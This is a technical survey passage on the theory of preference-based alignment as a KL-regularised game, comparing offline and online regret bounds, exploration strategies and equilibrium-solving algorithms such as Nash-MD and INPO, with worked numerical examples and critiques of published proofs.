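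The coefficient C_uni measures one-sided coverage, as in Cui and Du's condition, but Zhang and colleagues define it using the class of candidate models. For each pair of responses, they take the largest ratio, over any two candidate models, of the models' squared disagreement on that pair to their mean squared disagreement on the data. They then average this ratio over the response pairs that arise when one player deviates from π*, and take the largest average over all deviations.

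Neither this condition nor the one in terms of π₀ is always weaker. If preferences depend linearly on ten known features, the ratio averages ten over the data, and C_uni stays near ten as long as no deviation goes far beyond the data in any feature. This can hold even when C is infinite. If the class lets every pair of 1,000 responses have its own probability, C_uni is about 500,000 for data from a uniform π₀, while C is 1. The proof would also work if one averaged the squared disagreement before taking the worst pair of models, which would reduce the coefficient to about 500. The remaining factor comes from deviations that always give the same response, which no best-responding opponent would choose at moderate η.

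The formula also depends on η through C_uni, because π* changes with η. In the example with the rare answer r, data from π₀ give C_uni ≈ e^(η/2)/4 in the world where r wins, which is about 5,500 at η = 20. The formula therefore still grows exponentially in η here, although η appears explicitly only in the factor η + η³.

Zhang and colleagues prove no lower bound. They describe their guarantee as the first without pessimism for KL-regularised games, but Wu and colleagues, whom they don't cite, had already proved one for preference games in 2025. Zhang and colleagues improve on that result with a factor polynomial in η, an extension to asymmetric games and a coverage condition that can exploit the structure of the model class. They also give a version that replaces the exact equilibrium with T self-play updates on the fitted payoffs, which adds an error of order η/√T.

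*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) extends the 1/n rate to games in which k players each have their own reward, with an extra factor of e^(ηk). The errors cancel because the players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, but computing such an equilibrium is generally intractable. The paper's practical algorithm therefore aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players may coordinate, and its error shrinks only as 1/√n.

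### A penalty that needs less coverage

The exponential factors come from the KL penalty, which lets a policy multiply an answer's probability by up to e^η. Other penalties limit these increases more tightly. An f-divergence has the form Σ π₀(a)·f(π(a)/π₀(a)) for a convex function f. KL uses f(t) = t·log t, whose second derivative is 1/t, so the slope of f rises more slowly as the ratio t = π(a)/π₀(a) grows. The χ² divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)², whose second derivative is always 2.

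*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies what this changes when the learner observes rewards. It is a later version of *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*. Under KL, its pessimistic algorithm needs on the order of η·log N/ε samples, multiplied by a coefficient for coverage of the optimal policy. The lower bound grows in proportion to the largest ratio between the optimal policy and π₀, so the dependence on coverage is unavoidable. If the second derivative of f is at least some α > 0, about η·log N/(αε) samples suffice without pessimism or a coverage coefficient, and a lower bound of the same order shows that this is the best possible rate.

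A second-order approximation shows why. An error e(a) in the estimated reward costs about

(η/2)·Σ π₀(a)·e(a)²/f″(π(a)/π₀(a)),

once the learner removes any error common to all answers. Under KL, dividing by f″ multiplies π₀(a) by the ratio π(a)/π₀(a), so the sum weights errors by the learned policy, and the data must cover that policy. When f″ is at least α, the weights are at most π₀(a)/α, and data from π₀ already control the sum.

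Zhao and colleagues extend their results to pairwise comparisons only under Bradley-Terry and place non-transitive preferences outside their scope. Lee and colleagues' squared-error bound covers strongly convex penalties in preference games, but for bilinear preferences with known features. For a general preference model and data from π₀, the sum-rule argument needs only a small change. The penalty's curvature limits Σ (π̃(b) − π̂(b))²/π₀(b) to 2ηX/α, where X is the gap, π̂ the learned policy and π̃ its strongest opponent. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

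X ≤ (2η/α)·Σ π₀(b)·v(b)²,

where v(b) is the error in the estimated probability that π̂ beats b. Under χ², α is 2 and π̂ gives no answer more than 1 + η/2 times its reference probability, so

n = 4η·(1 + η/2)·log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons suffice. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that is about 5,900 comparisons at η = 1 and 240,000 at η = 10. The sum-rule bound for KL at η = 10 is about 8 × 10¹³.

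The two penalties define different equilibria, and the χ² learner needs less data partly because its equilibrium is closer to π₀. In the rare-answer example with η = 20, π₀ produces r about 0.0045% of the time. If r always wins, the KL equilibrium produces it about half the time and the χ² equilibrium about 0.027%. The χ² learner doesn't need the 11,000 pairs because its target policy rarely produces r, even when r is the better answer.

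## Does an online learner need to explore deliberately?

An online learner chooses its own comparisons, so it can get stuck in a way that a learner with a fixed dataset can't. Suppose B beats A with probability 0.6 but happens to lose their first comparison. Without a KL penalty, a learner that treats this result as the true preference always answers A. If it also samples both responses in each pair from its own policy, it compares A with A forever. Its gap stays at 0.1, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

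Optimistic algorithms avoid this by deliberately choosing comparisons whose outcome is still uncertain. The KL penalty may make that unnecessary, because it leaves some probability on every response the reference policy can give. If π₀ is 50–50 and the learner wrongly estimates that A always wins, it still answers B 38% of the time at η = 1 and 0.7% of the time at η = 10.

### Greedy sampling against the reference policy

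The online algorithm of Wu and colleagues relies on this leftover randomness. It starts with π₀ as its policy. In each round it receives a prompt, samples one response from its current policy and the other from π₀, and gets the oracle's preference between them. It then refits the preference model to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood. The equilibrium of the fitted model becomes the next policy, and the algorithm never calculates how uncertain its estimates are.

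Much of the exploration in greedy sampling comes from the second response, which the algorithm draws from the reference policy. In the example with A and B, the reference policy is 50–50, so the two responses differ in half of the pairs, whatever the learner's policy. If both responses came from the learner's policy at η = 10, only 1.3% of the pairs would compare A with B.

This exploration adds nothing to the regret, because the regret doesn't include the gap of π₀. It doesn't include the gap of Ye and colleagues' enhancer either, but their algorithm has to search for an enhancer that produces uncertain comparisons, while π₀ is available from the start.

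### The size of the first logarithmic bound

Wu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret over T rounds is of order

e^η·d·log(NT/δ).

N is the number of candidate preference models, and d is their eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that has fitted the earlier comparisons can still mispredict new ones. The bound was the first for general preferences to grow more slowly than √T.

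The factor e^η understates what the proof delivers. The last line of the proof, in the appendix, reads

4η·e^(3η)·(4η²·e^(6η) + 1)·d·log(NT/δ).

At η = 1 the factor multiplying d is about 130,000, whereas e^η is about 2.7. For larger η the factor grows like η³·e^(9η). Comparing two policies term by term contributes e^(8η), as it did in the offline bound, and a further change of distribution adds the last e^η. Wu and colleagues say their theorem concerns growth in T. Lee and colleagues also give the factor as e^(9η).

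The regret bound also grows faster than log T, because d itself depends on T. Take a class with just two models, one in which A always beats B and one in which B always beats A. A single comparison settles which is right, but later comparisons still add to d. After j comparisons of the pair, the next one adds 1/(λ + j), where λ is a fixed positive constant. With λ = 1, d is 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million, so it grows like log T. Multiplying it by log(NT/δ) gives a regret bound of order (log T)², the rate that Lee and colleagues attribute to the theorem.

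The proof also has a small gap. The eluder dimension bounds the total uncertainty of the comparisons that occur, but the proof requires a bound on the total uncertainty the learner expects before sampling each pair. The two totals can differ by chance. A standard concentration argument closes the gap by replacing d with about 1.6·(d + log(2/δ)).

### Regret without the eluder dimension

The eluder dimension can be very large for a flexible class of models, and then the bound says little. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse the same algorithm and remove d altogether. Under the same assumptions, they prove regret of order

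η·e^(3η)·log T·log(NT/δ).

Their proof starts by bounding the gap of the policy π̂ in round t:

gap ≤ 2η·e^η·s²,

where s² is the fitted model's mean squared error on pairs with one response from π̂ and the other from π₀. This is the squared-error argument based on the sum rule, with errors weighted by π₀. It avoids the term-by-term comparison of policies, and with it the factor e^(9η).

Next, the proof uses the fact that maximum likelihood fits the past well. If one adds up the fitted model's mean squared errors on the distributions that produced the earlier pairs, the total is at most 6·log(2NT³/δ), with high probability. In each earlier round, one response came from π₀ and the other from the policy of that round. All these policies are exponential reweightings of π₀ with scores between 0 and 1, so their probabilities for any response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). The error on today's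 pairs is therefore at most e^(2η) times the error on the pairs of any earlier round. Averaging over the t − 1 earlier rounds gives

s² ≤ 6·e^(2η)·log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).

Adding up 1/(t − 1) over T rounds gives the factor log T.

An analysis needs the eluder dimension when the learner's next comparison might come from a region it has never sampled. Here, every earlier round's sampling distribution is within a factor of e^(2η) of the current one, so the learner can't make large prediction errors for many rounds.

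When Wang and colleagues keep d in the bound, they can skip the comparison with earlier rounds, and the regret is of order

η·e^η·(d + log(1/δ))·log(NT/δ).

The table shows the factors that multiply d or log T in the three bounds, using the constants in the proofs. Each bound also contains a logarithm of N, T and 1/δ.

| η | Wu and colleagues, times d | Wang and colleagues, times d | Wang and colleagues, times log T |
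|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 190 | 7.8 | 27 |
| 1 | 130,000 | 26 | 240 |
| 2 | 8.4 billion | 140 | 9,700 |
| 5 | 7 × 10²² | 7,000 | 200 million |

Even the improved bounds become informative only after many comparisons. A learner that never moves from π₀ has a gap of at most η/8, so its regret is at most ηT/8. With 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, the bound that does not involve d falls below ηT/8 after about 1.6 million comparisons at η = 1, and after about 46 million at η = 2.

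The argument still works if the learner never samples from its current policy. If both responses in each pair came from π₀ and the learner still refitted its policy every round, the same steps would give a factor of e^(2η) instead of e^(3η). Sampling from the learned policy therefore weakens the guarantee in this worst-case analysis, so the analysis can't explain any advantage that online data may have over comparisons sampled from π₀ in advance.

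Under Bradley-Terry preferences, Wang and colleagues measure regret in penalised reward, and the factor falls to η·e^(2η), with N now counting reward functions. They prove a bound of the same order for a learner that observes a noisy reward for one response per round instead of a comparison:

η·e^(2η)·log T·log(NT/δ).

### When greedy sampling is slow

The earlier example shows that greedy sampling can't entirely avoid an exponential factor. In that example, π₀ gives a rare answer r with probability e^(−η/2) and a common answer A otherwise. Suppose r always beats A. Until the learner sees a comparison between the two, the maximum likelihood estimate may be the model in which r always loses.

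If it does, the learner almost always answers A. It then sees a comparison with r only when π₀ supplies one, which takes e^(η/2) rounds on average. Until then, the policy has a gap of about (ln 2)/η in each round. At η = 20, this means about 22,000 rounds with a gap of 0.035, or a total regret of about 760. A learner that deliberately compared r with A in the first round would have a regret of about 0.035.

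The exponential growth here is e^(η/2), slower than the e^(3η) in the proofs, but it is still enough to separate greedy sampling from deliberate exploration in a problem with only two candidate models.

Wang and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that explores deliberately. It computes its policy exactly as greedy sampling does and samples the first response from that policy. It then chooses the second response to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. A comparison is uncertain if two candidate models can give very different predictions for it, relative to how much their predictions differ on the recorded comparisons. They name the algorithm GP-UCB, after the upper confidence bounds that optimistic algorithms use, although it adds no bonus to the estimated preferences. A bonus would break the sum rule, which the fitted model therefore still satisfies.

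Its regret, up to logarithmic factors, is at most of order

ηd or √(dT), whichever is smaller.

The exponential factor disappears because the learner no longer relies on π₀ to produce the responses that matter. An opponent can gain only where the fitted model is wrong, and the algorithm always compares its own response with the one for which the model's error could be largest. With the proof's constants, the factor multiplying d is about 9.5η, or 47 at η = 5, compared with 7,000 for greedy sampling. The √(dT) bound doesn't depend on η, so it holds in the limit where the penalty vanishes.

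This algorithm is much harder to run on a language model. Each round requires a search over every possible response and, for each response, over pairs of candidate models. Most strings of tokens are also unlike anything in the data, so the most uncertain response might well be one that no annotator could judge sensibly.

### Which bound is better at which η

Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee under strong regularisation and deliberate exploration has the better one under weak regularisation. For general preferences, greedy sampling has the smaller bound roughly when

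e^(3η)·log T ≤ d.

With a million rounds, this requires an eluder dimension of at least 280 at η = 1, 5,600 at η = 2 and 45 million at η = 5. A class of neural networks might meet the first two thresholds, but a dimension of 45 million would make either bound useless in practice.

This comparison is between upper bounds, so it shows only that the available bound for deliberate exploration grows with d, not that deliberate exploration does worse under a strong penalty. The rare-answer example is firmer evidence that greedy sampling can do worse when η is large, because it shows an actual case.

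For general preferences, a learner can combine the two algorithms, since they compute their policies in the same way and differ only in how they choose the second response. The learner could toss a coin in each round to decide whether that response comes from π₀ or from the search for uncertainty. Each proof would still apply to the half of the rounds that use its algorithm's choice, so the regret would be at most about twice the smaller of the two bounds.

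Wang and colleagues test the trade-off in a simulation where the learner observes rewards rather than comparisons. The simulation has three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They average ten runs of 5,000 rounds at each of ten values of η between 0.5 and 2,000. The baseline is K-UCB, the optimistic algorithm from *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, which adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward and has regret of order η·d·log(NT/δ).

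Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate η, and K-UCB overtook it as η grew. The theory predicts this direction but not where the crossover lies, although Wang and colleagues say the results closely match it. With nine combinations of prompt and response, d can't exceed about 71 over 5,000 rounds. The condition for rewards, e^(2η)·log T ≤ d, then favours greedy sampling only up to about η = 1, which covers just the two smallest values in the simulation. Greedy sampling can evidently do well even where its bound is worse than K-UCB's.

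### Feature coverage instead of an exponential factor

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* removes the exponential factor in another way. It does so for the bilinear preferences introduced earlier, where the features φ of each response are known and the skew-symmetric matrix Θ is unknown. Here k is the number of features, since d already stands for the eluder dimension.

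Lee and colleagues' version of greedy sampling draws the first response from the equilibrium of the fitted model and the second from an exploration policy ρ instead of π₀. Their theorem requires responses from ρ to vary in every direction of the feature space. Formally, if the matrix φφᵀ is averaged over prompts and responses from ρ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average, C_min, must be positive.

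For three responses equally spaced around a circle, C_min is 0.5 if ρ is uniform and about 0.28 if ρ has the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the earlier cycle example. C_min cannot exceed 1/k, because no feature vector is longer than 1.

Coverage means that data from comparisons with ρ also limit the error against any other opponent. As before, if E is the error in the estimated matrix, then the error in the log-odds between a response with features φ and any opposing response is at most the length of Eφ. When the opposing response is drawn from ρ, the average squared error is at least C_min times the square of that length. The worst squared error against any opponent is therefore at most 1/C_min times the average squared error against ρ. This bound doesn't depend on how much more often an opponent uses a response than π₀ does, so it has no factor of e^η.

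The learner's own response still comes from a policy that changes every round. To handle it, Lee and colleagues treat each comparison as a vector with k² entries and show that the total surprise from such vectors grows only like k²·log T. The error in the estimated matrix contributes another k²·log T. With a logistic link, regret is at most of order

η·k⁴·(log T)²/C_min or k²·√(T/C_min)·log T, whichever is smaller.

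Both expressions omit a factor that grows with the strength of the strongest preference. If κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible log-odds, the first expression grows like 1/κ and the second like 1/√κ. The value of 1/κ is about 11 when the strongest preference has probability 0.9, and about 101 when it has probability 0.99.

The logarithmic bound is now linear in η. It also holds for the other strongly convex penalties that the squared-error bound covers, whereas Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues treat only KL. The fit that Lee and colleagues use is also a convex optimisation problem, so it is easier to compute than a search through an arbitrary class.

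The number of comparisons needed rises steeply with the number of features. Suppose there are ten features, C_min is 0.1, κ is 1/4 and η = 1. Ignoring a constant that the theorem doesn't state, reaching an average gap of 0.1 takes about 1.4 billion comparisons. With 1,000 features, k⁴/C_min alone is at least 10¹⁵. In the ten-feature example, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two bounds after about 100 million comparisons at η = 1 and about 18 billion at η = 10.

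The exponential factor can also remain in the coverage constant C_min. In the rare-answer example, if r and A have one feature each and the exploration policy ρ is π₀, then C_min is the probability of r under π₀, which is e^(−η/2). At η = 20, 1/C_min is therefore about 22,000, the same as the average wait for an informative comparison. Choosing a ρ that explores better than π₀ removes the factor here. If ρ produces r and A equally often, C_min is 0.5 at every η.

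This version of greedy sampling therefore does explore deliberately, but how it explores is fixed before any preferences are collected. Lee and colleagues argue that developers already do something similar when they collect responses from several language models or at several sampling temperatures. They also show that a learner can find an approximate exploration policy with an overhead that doesn't grow with T, if the prompts cover the feature space. Neither practice guarantees a particular C_min, and a developer who uses a neural network's internal features would have to measure it.

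### Exploring first and then committing

The second algorithm in the same paper, explore-then-commit, explores for the first n rounds by drawing both responses from ρ. It then fits Θ once, computes the equilibrium and plays it for the remaining rounds.

This algorithm is designed for a matrix Θ of low rank. Θ is skew-symmetric, so its rank is even, and Lee and colleagues write the limit on the rank as 2r. The circular cycle with two features has r = 1, as does a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward if one feature is constant. The learner penalises the sum of the matrix's singular values. This favours low-rank estimates, so the learner needs fewer comparisons when r is small.

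After n exploratory comparisons, the squared-error bound gives a gap of at most ηK/n, where K is of order r·log(k/δ)/(κ²·C_min⁴). Each exploratory round adds at most a constant to the regret, and each later round adds at most ηK/n. The total is of order

n + T·ηK/n,

which is smallest when n = √(ηKT). Regret is then of order √(ηKT). Without the benefit of squaring, the gap after exploration would be of order √(K/n), and the best choice of n would give regret of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The theorem offers both guarantees, so a learner can use the second when η is very large.

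The √T here arises for a different reason than in the unregularised game. The estimate improves at the fast rate, but the learner incurs regret during a long period of exploration and then stops learning. If only the final policy matters, the learner can explore for all T rounds and finish with a gap of order ηK/T. A developer who trains a model before releasing it has little reason to minimise regret during training.

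Lee and colleagues describe the regret as having no polynomial dependence on the number of features, k, except through C_min. But 1/C_min is at least k, so the factor 1/C_min² contributes at least k². The theorem also requires T to be at least of order k·r/C_min⁴, which is about k⁵ in the best case. Ignoring logarithms, slopes, η and r, explore-then-commit has the smaller bound when T is between about k⁵ and k⁶, and greedy sampling has the smaller bound for larger T. With 100 features, that range is 10 billion to a trillion comparisons.

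### Games with several steps

*Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) obtains similar rates for games with a KL penalty in which the players' actions also change the situation they face next. A preference game is a special case of these games, with one step and a symmetric payoff. Lee and colleagues follow that paper in giving a logarithmic bound for strong regularisation and a bound of order √T for weak regularisation.

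They group it with 2025 work by Yang and colleagues on regularised games. In both, the learner gets feedback only on the actions the players take, and both assume a procedure that returns the equilibrium of an estimated game. According to Lee and colleagues, work of this kind mostly assumes either a short list of actions or known features for each pair of actions.

The next table lists the online bounds for preference games, omitting constants and the slope κ. All the results assume that the model class contains the true preference model and that the learner can compute the equilibrium of a fitted model.

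| Algorithm | Further assumptions | Regret, apart from η | Factor for η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | KL penalty, finite class | d·log(NT/δ) | η·e^(3η) + η³·e^(9η) |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | KL penalty, finite class | log T·log(NT/δ) | η·e^(3η) |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | KL penalty, finite class | (d + log(1/δ))·log(NT/δ) | η·e^η |
| Most uncertain second response, Wang and colleagues | KL penalty, finite class | d, or √(dT), up to logarithms | η, or none |
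| Greedy, Lee and colleagues | Strongly convex penalty, bilinear preferences, feature coverage | k⁴·(log T)²/C_min, or k²·√(T/C_min)·log T | η, or none |
| Explore-then-commit, Lee and colleagues | As above, with rank at most 2r | √(rT)/C_min², or r^(1/3)·T^(2/3)/C_min^(4/3), up to logarithms | √η, or none |

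## Can the equilibrium be computed once preferences are estimated?

The sample-complexity theorems for fixed datasets and online learning assume an equilibrium oracle that solves any preference model exactly. An online learner must call this oracle each time it refits the model, which can be every round. When there are few enough responses to store in a table, several algorithms provably approximate the oracle, and the computation they need grows with η. For neural networks, the known guarantees require strong assumptions. Below, P is the preference model and π* is its equilibrium.

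### Strong regularisation makes the problem easy

The simplest method is the repeated substitution from the worked cycle. Each new policy is proportional to π₀(a)·exp(η·u(a)), where u(a) is a's win rate against the current policy. This converges for every preference model when η is below 2.

To see why, run one step from two different policies whose probabilities differ by a total of D. The difference in u(a) between them varies by at most D across responses, so the difference in the exponent varies by at most ηD. Hoeffding's lemma then limits the KL divergence between the two new policies to (ηD)²/8, and Pinsker's inequality limits their total difference to ηD/2. If one of the starting policies is π*, which the step leaves unchanged, the other policy's total difference from π* after the step is at most η/2 times what it was before.

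At η = 1, five repetitions from any starting policy bring the gap below 0.0025. Greedy sampling's guarantees are practical only for η up to about 2, and in that range the equilibrium is easy to compute with a table of responses. For larger η, whether the routine converges depends on the preferences. In a cycle with win probabilities of 0.9 and a uniform reference policy, it fails once η exceeds about 4.3.

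### Playing against a mixture

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, works for any η. The "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a policy in small steps and penalise each step by its KL divergence from a base policy. With a learning rate α, each update has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy geometrically with the reference policy: ν(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−α/η)·π₀(a)^(α/η).
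2. Compute each response's win rate against the mixture ν.
3. Raise the probability of responses that do well: π_{t+1}(a) ∝ ν(a)·exp(α·P(a beats ν)).

With α = 2η/(t + 2) at update t, Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π*‖π_t) ≤ 8/(τ²(t + 1)) = 8η²/(t + 1), where τ = 1/η.

The proof tracks the divergence from the equilibrium, K_t = KL(π*‖π_t). Mixing with π₀ replaces K_t by at most

(1 − α/η)·K_t + (α/η)·[KL(π*‖π₀) − KL(ν‖π₀)].

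The third step then adds at most α·[1/2 − P(π* beats ν)] + 2α². The terms in square brackets combine into α·[1/2 − J(π*, ν)], which is never positive because π* guarantees itself at least 1/2 against every opponent. What remains is

K_{t+1} ≤ (1 − α/η)·K_t + 2α².

At t = 0 the learning rate equals η, so the first term vanishes and K₁ ≤ 2η². For later updates, suppose K_t ≤ 8η²/(t + 1). Substituting this and α = 2η/(t + 2) gives

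K_{t+1} ≤ [8η²/(t + 2)]·[t/(t + 1) + 1/(t + 2)] ≤ 8η²/(t + 2),

which completes the induction.

At η = 10, the theorem guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. The term 2α² is larger than necessary. Replacing it with α²/8, by Hoeffding's lemma, tightens the bound on the divergence to η²/(2(t + 1)) and reduces the number of updates to about 5,000.

The learning rate has to shrink because, with a constant α, the algorithm settles at a point other than the game's equilibrium. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t in the update shows that the mixture ν is then the equilibrium of a game with a slightly stronger penalty, where η − α replaces η. The published schedule also discards the starting policy, since the first mixture is π₀. An online learner therefore gains nothing by starting from the previous round's equilibrium unless it changes the schedule.

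### Self-play from single comparisons

The algorithm in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, INPO, drops the mixture as an opponent and lets the policy play against itself:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−α/η)·π₀(a)^(α/η)·exp(α·P(a beats π_t)).

Estimating the win rate P(a beats π_t) directly would take many comparisons for every response. INPO avoids this with a loss that needs one comparison per pair. For a candidate policy π and two responses a and b, let

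h(a, b) = log(π(a)/π(b)) − (1 − α/η)·log(π_t(a)/π_t(b)) − (α/η)·log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)).

The algorithm samples pairs of responses from π_t, queries the oracle for the better response in each pair, and chooses π to minimise the average of (h(winner, loser) − α/2)².

The target for h(a, b) is α/2 if a wins and −α/2 if it loses, so the average target is α·(P(a, b) − 1/2). The update needs a different value, which depends on how a and b each fare against π_t, not against each other. Because h(a, b) is a score for a minus a score for b, least squares can't fit every pair separately, and instead gives a the average of its targets over all its opponents in the data. Those opponents come from π_t, so the average is α·(P(a beats π_t) − 1/2), as required. The loss uses only ratios of probabilities, so the learner never has to compute a normalising constant over all responses.

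This argument fails if the responses in each pair aren't independent samples from π_t. In the paper's experiments, the model generates eight responses to each prompt, a tournament of eleven comparisons finds the best and the worst, and training uses only that pair. The tournament takes fewer comparisons than the 28 needed to compare every pair, but its winner and loser are not independent samples, so the proof doesn't cover the loss.

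For exact updates, the average of INPO's policies reaches a duality gap of ε after about 1/ε² updates, up to logarithms. With a shrinking learning rate, the last policy satisfies

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 32·C²·η²/(T + 1), with C = max(B/η, 1),

where B is an assumed bound on |log(π(a)/π₀(a))|. Exact updates satisfy this assumption automatically when α is at most η. Each update sets log(π_{t+1}(a)/π₀(a)), up to a constant, to a weighted average of its previous value and η times a win rate. It therefore never varies by more than η across responses, so B is at most η and C is 1.

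With a finite number of comparisons, each regression has an error. If the error shifts the new policy's log-probabilities by up to ξ, it can add up to ξ to the divergence, so this argument preserves the 1/T rate only if ξ falls like 1/t². The paper leaves the finite-sample analysis to future work. Its experiments ran three rounds, after which the last-policy bound is 6.4η² even with perfect regressions. The reference policy's divergence is at most η/2, because π* must at least tie with it after penalties. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement over the reference policy only if η is below about 0.08.

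### Why self-play can go in circles

Munos and colleagues doubt that the last policy of self-play converges to the equilibrium, even in the tabular case. In the A–B–C cycle, a policy that favours A makes C attractive. Once the policy favours C, B becomes attractive, and then A again. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the equilibrium, but each update also pushes it around the cycle.

With win probabilities of 0.9 and a uniform reference policy, the balance between the two effects has a simple form. Near the equilibrium, an update multiplies the policy's distance from it by

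√((1 − α/η)² + 0.053·α²).

The first term comes from the penalty and the second from the circling. Without a penalty, the factor is above 1 at every learning rate α, so the policy spirals outwards. With a penalty, it spirals inwards if α is below 2/(1/η + 0.053·η).

| η | Largest α that converges | Updates to get ten times closer, at the best α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 27 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2,500 |
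| 1,000 | 0.04 | 250,000 |

At a larger α, the policy keeps circling, although its bounded ratio to π₀ limits how far it can move. INPO's last-policy theorem is consistent with this because its learning rate, of order η/t, eventually falls below the threshold, after about 5 updates at η = 10 and about 530 at η = 100.

Munos and colleagues also mention an earlier proof, by Shani and colleagues in 2024, that the last policy converges under the same update. The proven convergence speed depends on the smallest probability π₀ gives to any response it can produce. If π₀ can produce all 10⁴⁴⁷ responses of 100 tokens, that probability is at most 10⁻⁴⁴⁷. INPO's bound doesn't depend on this probability when B is at most η.

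The average of the policies can converge even if the individual policies keep cycling, and many older guarantees for games cover only this average. Munos and colleagues also test Nash-EMA, which plays against a single network whose weights are a moving average of past weights, so it doesn't need to store every past policy. They note that averaging the weights does not necessarily average the policies, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

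Optimistic mirror descent counters the circling by predicting the next win rates. In the update, it replaces the current win rate u_t(a) with 2·u_t(a) − u_{t−1}(a), which is the next win rate if the latest change repeats. In the same cycle without a penalty, plain self-play with α = 1 moves about 2.6% further from the equilibrium at each update, while the optimistic version moves about 2.9% closer. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies the idea to language models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods for the game without a penalty.

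A recent result improves the rate for the average policy in this unregularised setting. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proves that under optimistic mirror descent with a constant learning rate, each player's total regret stays bounded however long they play. In a two-player constant-sum game, the gap of the average policy is therefore of order 1/T. The constant depends on the number of responses K, but the proof doesn't specify how, so the theorem doesn't give a usable numerical bound for a language model.

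An earlier result by the same author bounds the gap with an explicit order, log K·log T/T, for K responses and T updates. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 with 10⁴⁴⁷ responses takes about 1.5 million updates at this rate and about 10 million at the older rate of √(log K/T). For a gap of 0.1, this rate requires no fewer updates than the older one. Both results assume that the learner sees the exact win rate of every response at every update.

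### Adding a second, temporary penalty

Proximal-point methods replace one hard game with a series of easy ones. In each outer step, Tiapkin and colleagues keep the penalty towards π₀ and add a second KL penalty, with coefficient 1/(ηγ), towards the policy π_k from the previous outer step. The two penalties together act like a single penalty towards a geometric mixture of π₀ and π_k, with an effective η of

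ηγ/(1 + γ).

At η = 10 and γ = 0.1, the effective η is 0.91, so repeated substitution solves each inner game quickly. The second penalty is ten times the first, the same ratio that Tiapkin and colleagues use in their simulated game. The second penalty doesn't change the final answer, because it is zero once the policy stops changing.

They prove that the last policy satisfies

KL(π*‖π_k) ≤ (1 + γ/2)^(−k)·KL(π*‖π₀) + 2η²r.

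The quantity r measures the error in the algorithm's solutions to the inner games. At an exact solution, shifting a little probability from one response to another leaves the penalised payoff unchanged to first order. r is the squared size of any first-order change that remains. At η = 10 and γ = 0.1, the first term falls below 0.01 after 128 outer steps, each with several inner updates. An r of 10⁻⁵ adds 0.002.

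A larger γ reduces the number of outer steps but makes the inner games harder. Keeping the effective η near 1 requires γ to be about 1/η, so the number of outer steps grows in proportion to η. For self-play in the cycle above, the number of updates grows like η².

### How the two errors add up

A solver that stops early on a fitted model leaves two errors. Let π be the policy it returns, ω the gap of π in the fitted game, and X its gap in the true game. Let π̃ be the best response to π under the true preferences, and v(b) the error in the fitted probability that π beats b. Since π scores at least 1/2 − ω against every opponent in the fitted game,

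X ≤ ω + Σ [π̃(b) − π(b)]·v(b).

The sum rule allows the subtraction of π(b), as in the squared-error proof, and the same Cauchy–Schwarz step now gives X ≤ ω + 2s·√(ηX), where s² is the fitted model's mean squared error on the relevant pairs. The last term is at most X/2 + 2ηs², so

X ≤ 2ω + 4ηs².

An imperfect solver therefore keeps the fast statistical rate if ω is small. Suppose the target error is 0.01, with η = 1, a billion candidate models and perfect coverage. Splitting the target equally between statistical error and solver error requires 76,000 comparisons, twice as many as with an exact solver, and an ω of 0.0025.

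Nash-MD's theorem bounds a KL divergence rather than a gap, but the divergence controls the gap. Tiapkin and colleagues split a policy's shortfall against any opponent into its shortfall against π* and a term that is small when both players are close to π*. For policies whose ratio to π₀ lies between e^(−η) and e^η, which include Nash-MD's, this leads to

gap ≤ (2 + 1/η + η/4)·KL(π*‖π).

At η = 1, Nash-MD's published bound then guarantees an ω of 0.0025 after about 10,400 updates, whereas the simple substitution takes five repetitions.

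In the online setting, a solver error of ω adds at most 2ω to the regret bound in each round, so the bound grows linearly in T if ω is fixed. To keep regret of order log T, ω has to fall like 1/t, which means the solver must become more accurate as data accumulate.

### From tables to neural networks

A language model has too many possible responses to list in a table, so developers approximate these updates by training the model. The language-model version of Nash-MD takes one gradient step per update instead of solving for the new policy exactly.

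It also mixes the two models one token at a time, which doesn't produce the mixture in the theorem. Suppose both models start a response with X or Y equally often, and their predictions after X are identical. After Y there are two possible continuations, to which one model gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.01 and 0.99. An equal geometric mixture over whole responses starts with Y only 17% of the time, because it gives less weight to responses on which the models disagree. Mixing token by token starts with Y 50% of the time. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this difference to future work. The sampling is also slow. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments after estimating that it would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

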